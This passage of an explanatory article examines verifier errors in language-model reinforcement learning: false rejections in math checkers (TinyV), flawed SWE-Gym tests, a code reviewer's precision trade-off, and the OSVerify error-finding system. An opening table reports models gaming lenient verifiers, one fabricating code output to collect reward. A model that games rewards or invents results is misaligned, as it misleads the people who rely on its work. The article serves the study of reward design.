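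| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | began with the word, then reasoned mostly correctly | stuck below its potential |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | wrote Python-like code and made up the output | collapse |

This supports the view that false acceptances are worse. Even the rule against English only delayed the model. It rejected nearly every right answer at first, but the model could still find a correct form that the verifier accepted. A verifier that rejected "n is less than 4" might likewise do little harm if models could write "n is at most 3" instead.

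However, avoiding a form that the verifier rejects can harm the model. For example, a verifier that has learned to reject redundant steps could teach a model to stop checking its answers. Egashira and colleagues also point out that a model can't learn a subject at all if the verifier rejects everything in it.

The verifier's error rate at the start of training predicted the damage poorly. The rule that accepted close answers on only one side of the right one accepted fewer wrong answers than the two-sided rule, but led to worse results. Using a perfect verifier for one training step in ten mostly kept models from getting stuck, but preventing the collapse required one on every second step.

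False rejections can be very common in real training. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 answers to mathematics problems that a widely used rule-based checker had marked wrong. Two language models agreed that 38.5% were correct, and a manual check of 200 of those found one mistake. The wrongly rejected answers included ones with words, unusual formatting or notation that differed from the answer key's, such as an interval where the key had an inequality.

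Early in reinforcement learning, the checker found no correct attempt for about half of the problems, while the language models found none for only 35%. On the roughly 15% of problems where they differed, the model being trained had produced at least one right answer but received no credit for it.

Xu and colleagues trained a small model, TinyV, to recheck rejected answers. For part of its training data, a larger model rewrote correct answers in other forms, and language models then confirmed that the rewritten answers were correct. This is much the same remedy as adding harmless rewordings to a verifier's training data.

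TinyV raised the average accuracy of two Qwen models over four benchmarks, from 51.8% to 54.5% for one and from 57.2% to 60.0% for the other. Most of the gain came from one benchmark whose answers are hard to check. On the other three, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 4.8. Xu and colleagues chose training problems on which the checker had rejected correct answers, so the benefit on an ordinary set of problems would probably be smaller.

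### When the model can't know what the verifier wants

Coding agents usually get their rewards from tests. SWE-Gym is a collection of tasks from open-source software projects. Each task describes a problem, and the agent gets a reward if its fix passes tests it can't see. In November 2026, Zhang, Xu and colleagues audited these tests in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*

Models from two companies read every check in the tests and flagged those that might reject a correct fix. A coding agent then wrote an alternative fix that followed the description and ran the tests on it. A task counted as flawed only if the tests rejected such a fix and the models considered the fix reasonable. Two of the researchers reviewed 45 of the flagged checks and agreed that 33 demanded something the agent couldn't have known.

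Of the 2,001 tasks judged, 55% were flawed in this way. Tasks that looked difficult were flawed more often. In a sample of 512, 74% of the tasks that a 9-billion-parameter model failed in all eight attempts were flawed, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved.

Developers often drop never-solved tasks from training, which would remove 40% of the flawed tasks in the sample. This would make little difference to what the model learns, because it learns nothing from a task when every attempt fails. The flawed tasks that affect the model are the ones it sometimes solves, and all of these would remain. They made up 16.6% of the tasks but 19.5% of the groups of attempts with differing rewards.

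One of these tasks was to add a warning to the data library pandas that a feature would be removed. The task description didn't give the wording, but the tests required the exact sentence the pandas developers had written. In one group of eight attempts, all added a warning, and two passed by reproducing that sentence. Four others failed only because of their wording. The usual GRPO formula gives the two that passed a score of +1.7 and the other six −0.6. Training therefore discourages the four with the wrong wording as much as attempts that really failed, and teaches the model to guess the required sentence.

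Zhang and colleagues then trained the same model on several sets of 512 tasks, three times each, and tested it on two benchmarks of software problems:

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited, with extra tests to catch wrong fixes | 62.6% | 57.3% |

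Every run on the audited tasks gained more, averaged over the two benchmarks, than any run on the original tasks. The gap opened late in training. On a separate set of problems, the model trained on the original tasks reached 52.5% after 30 steps and then fell to 48.0% by step 80, while the model trained on the audited tasks reached 53.0%. The first model's decline suggests that false rejections do more than slow learning, because a model that was only learning more slowly should have been catching up by then.

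The gap may have another cause, because the audit also replaced never-solved tasks that had faulty tests with hard tasks that the model could sometimes solve during training. Zhang and colleagues can't separate the two effects. Still, the results suggest that Agrawal and colleagues worry too little about false rejections. In the arithmetic experiments, the model could drop a formatting symbol without harm. In the pandas task, it couldn't work out which of many correct warnings the tests would accept, so it was rewarded for matching an arbitrary detail.

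The audit provides less evidence about false acceptances. At least 26% of the distinct fixes that passed were wrong. Adding extra tests made no detectable difference to the model, but these tests covered only 143 of the 512 tasks and caught only about a quarter of the wrong fixes. The two benchmarks also accept some wrong fixes, so their scores might not reflect an improvement.

### What false alarms cost a human reviewer

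A programmer who gets a false alarm from a code reviewer has to spend time finding out that nothing is wrong. After enough false alarms, the programmer may stop reading the warnings. Trębacz explains that OpenAI therefore accepted a modest loss of recall in its code reviewer in return for fewer false alarms and more trust. The aim is to make only comments whose expected value is positive:

(chance it is right × cost saved) − cost of checking − (chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm).

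Suppose that catching a bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and the annoyance and lost trust from a false alarm are as bad as losing another 10 minutes. A comment is then worth making if it has more than a 21% chance of being right. If the annoyance and lost trust are as bad as losing 40 minutes, the chance has to be more than 45%.

Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. Giving the reviewer access to the whole project and letting it run code helped it catch more serious problems and raise fewer false alarms. This makes sense because whether a change is harmless often depends on code elsewhere.

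Trębacz takes a different view of verifiers that only supply rewards during training, where catching as many mistakes as possible matters more and over-sensitivity is acceptable. The risk is that the model being trained becomes overly cautious or adopts a strange style to get higher rewards. Given what happened with SWE-Gym, an over-sensitive reward seems acceptable only if the task makes clear what a correct answer must contain.

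### Separating the search for errors from the verdict

When good solutions are rare and experts review what the verifier accepts, a false rejection may throw away an important result, but every wrong solution accepted takes up an expert's time. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) limit the share of correct solutions that the verifier rejects, then try to catch as many wrong ones as possible within that limit.

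Their system, OSVerify, splits the work between two roles:

1. The proposer looks for possible errors. It reads the whole solution, then splits it into smaller and smaller parts and searches each one.
2. The validator gets the problem, the full solution and one proposed error. It decides whether the error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution.
3. The validator judges each proposed error 16 times. If it calls any one of them serious often enough, the system rejects the solution.

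The proposer can raise false alarms because the validator should dismiss them. The validator has the easier job because it checks a specific claim instead of searching a long proof. But it has to be reliable, because the system rejects a correct solution if the validator confirms even one false alarm. If the proposer raised 20 false alarms on each correct solution and the validator had an independent 1% chance of confirming each one, the system would reject about 18% of correct solutions.

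Nie and colleagues compared OSVerify with asking the same model for a verdict on the whole solution 16 times and counting the votes. Both methods could reject at most 5% of the correct solutions. These are the shares of wrong solutions that each one caught, using the open model gpt-oss-120b:

| Method | Putnam problems | Hard2Verify | Research problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
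| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

On average, experts would have to read 46% fewer wrong solutions than with voting, or 57% fewer with the trained validator. These figures are probably a little optimistic, because Nie and colleagues chose the cut-off for rejection using the same solutions they used for the comparison. On new solutions, that cut-off could reject more than 5% of the correct ones.

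Using stronger models, OSVerify also checked 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI and found mistakes in all of them. Experts confirmed that the mistakes were real, but the preprints' main conclusions held after corrections.

Nie and colleagues trained the validator on errors claimed by the proposer. If the solution was correct, the claim had to be false or the error minor, so they used it as an example of something the validator should dismiss. If the solution was wrong, they didn't assume that the claimed error was the reason. They gave an untrained validator the reference answer and had it check the claim five times, labelled the error serious only if at least three checks agreed, and discarded the other claims. A pipeline that injects errors could likewise treat its editor's changes as claims to be checked.
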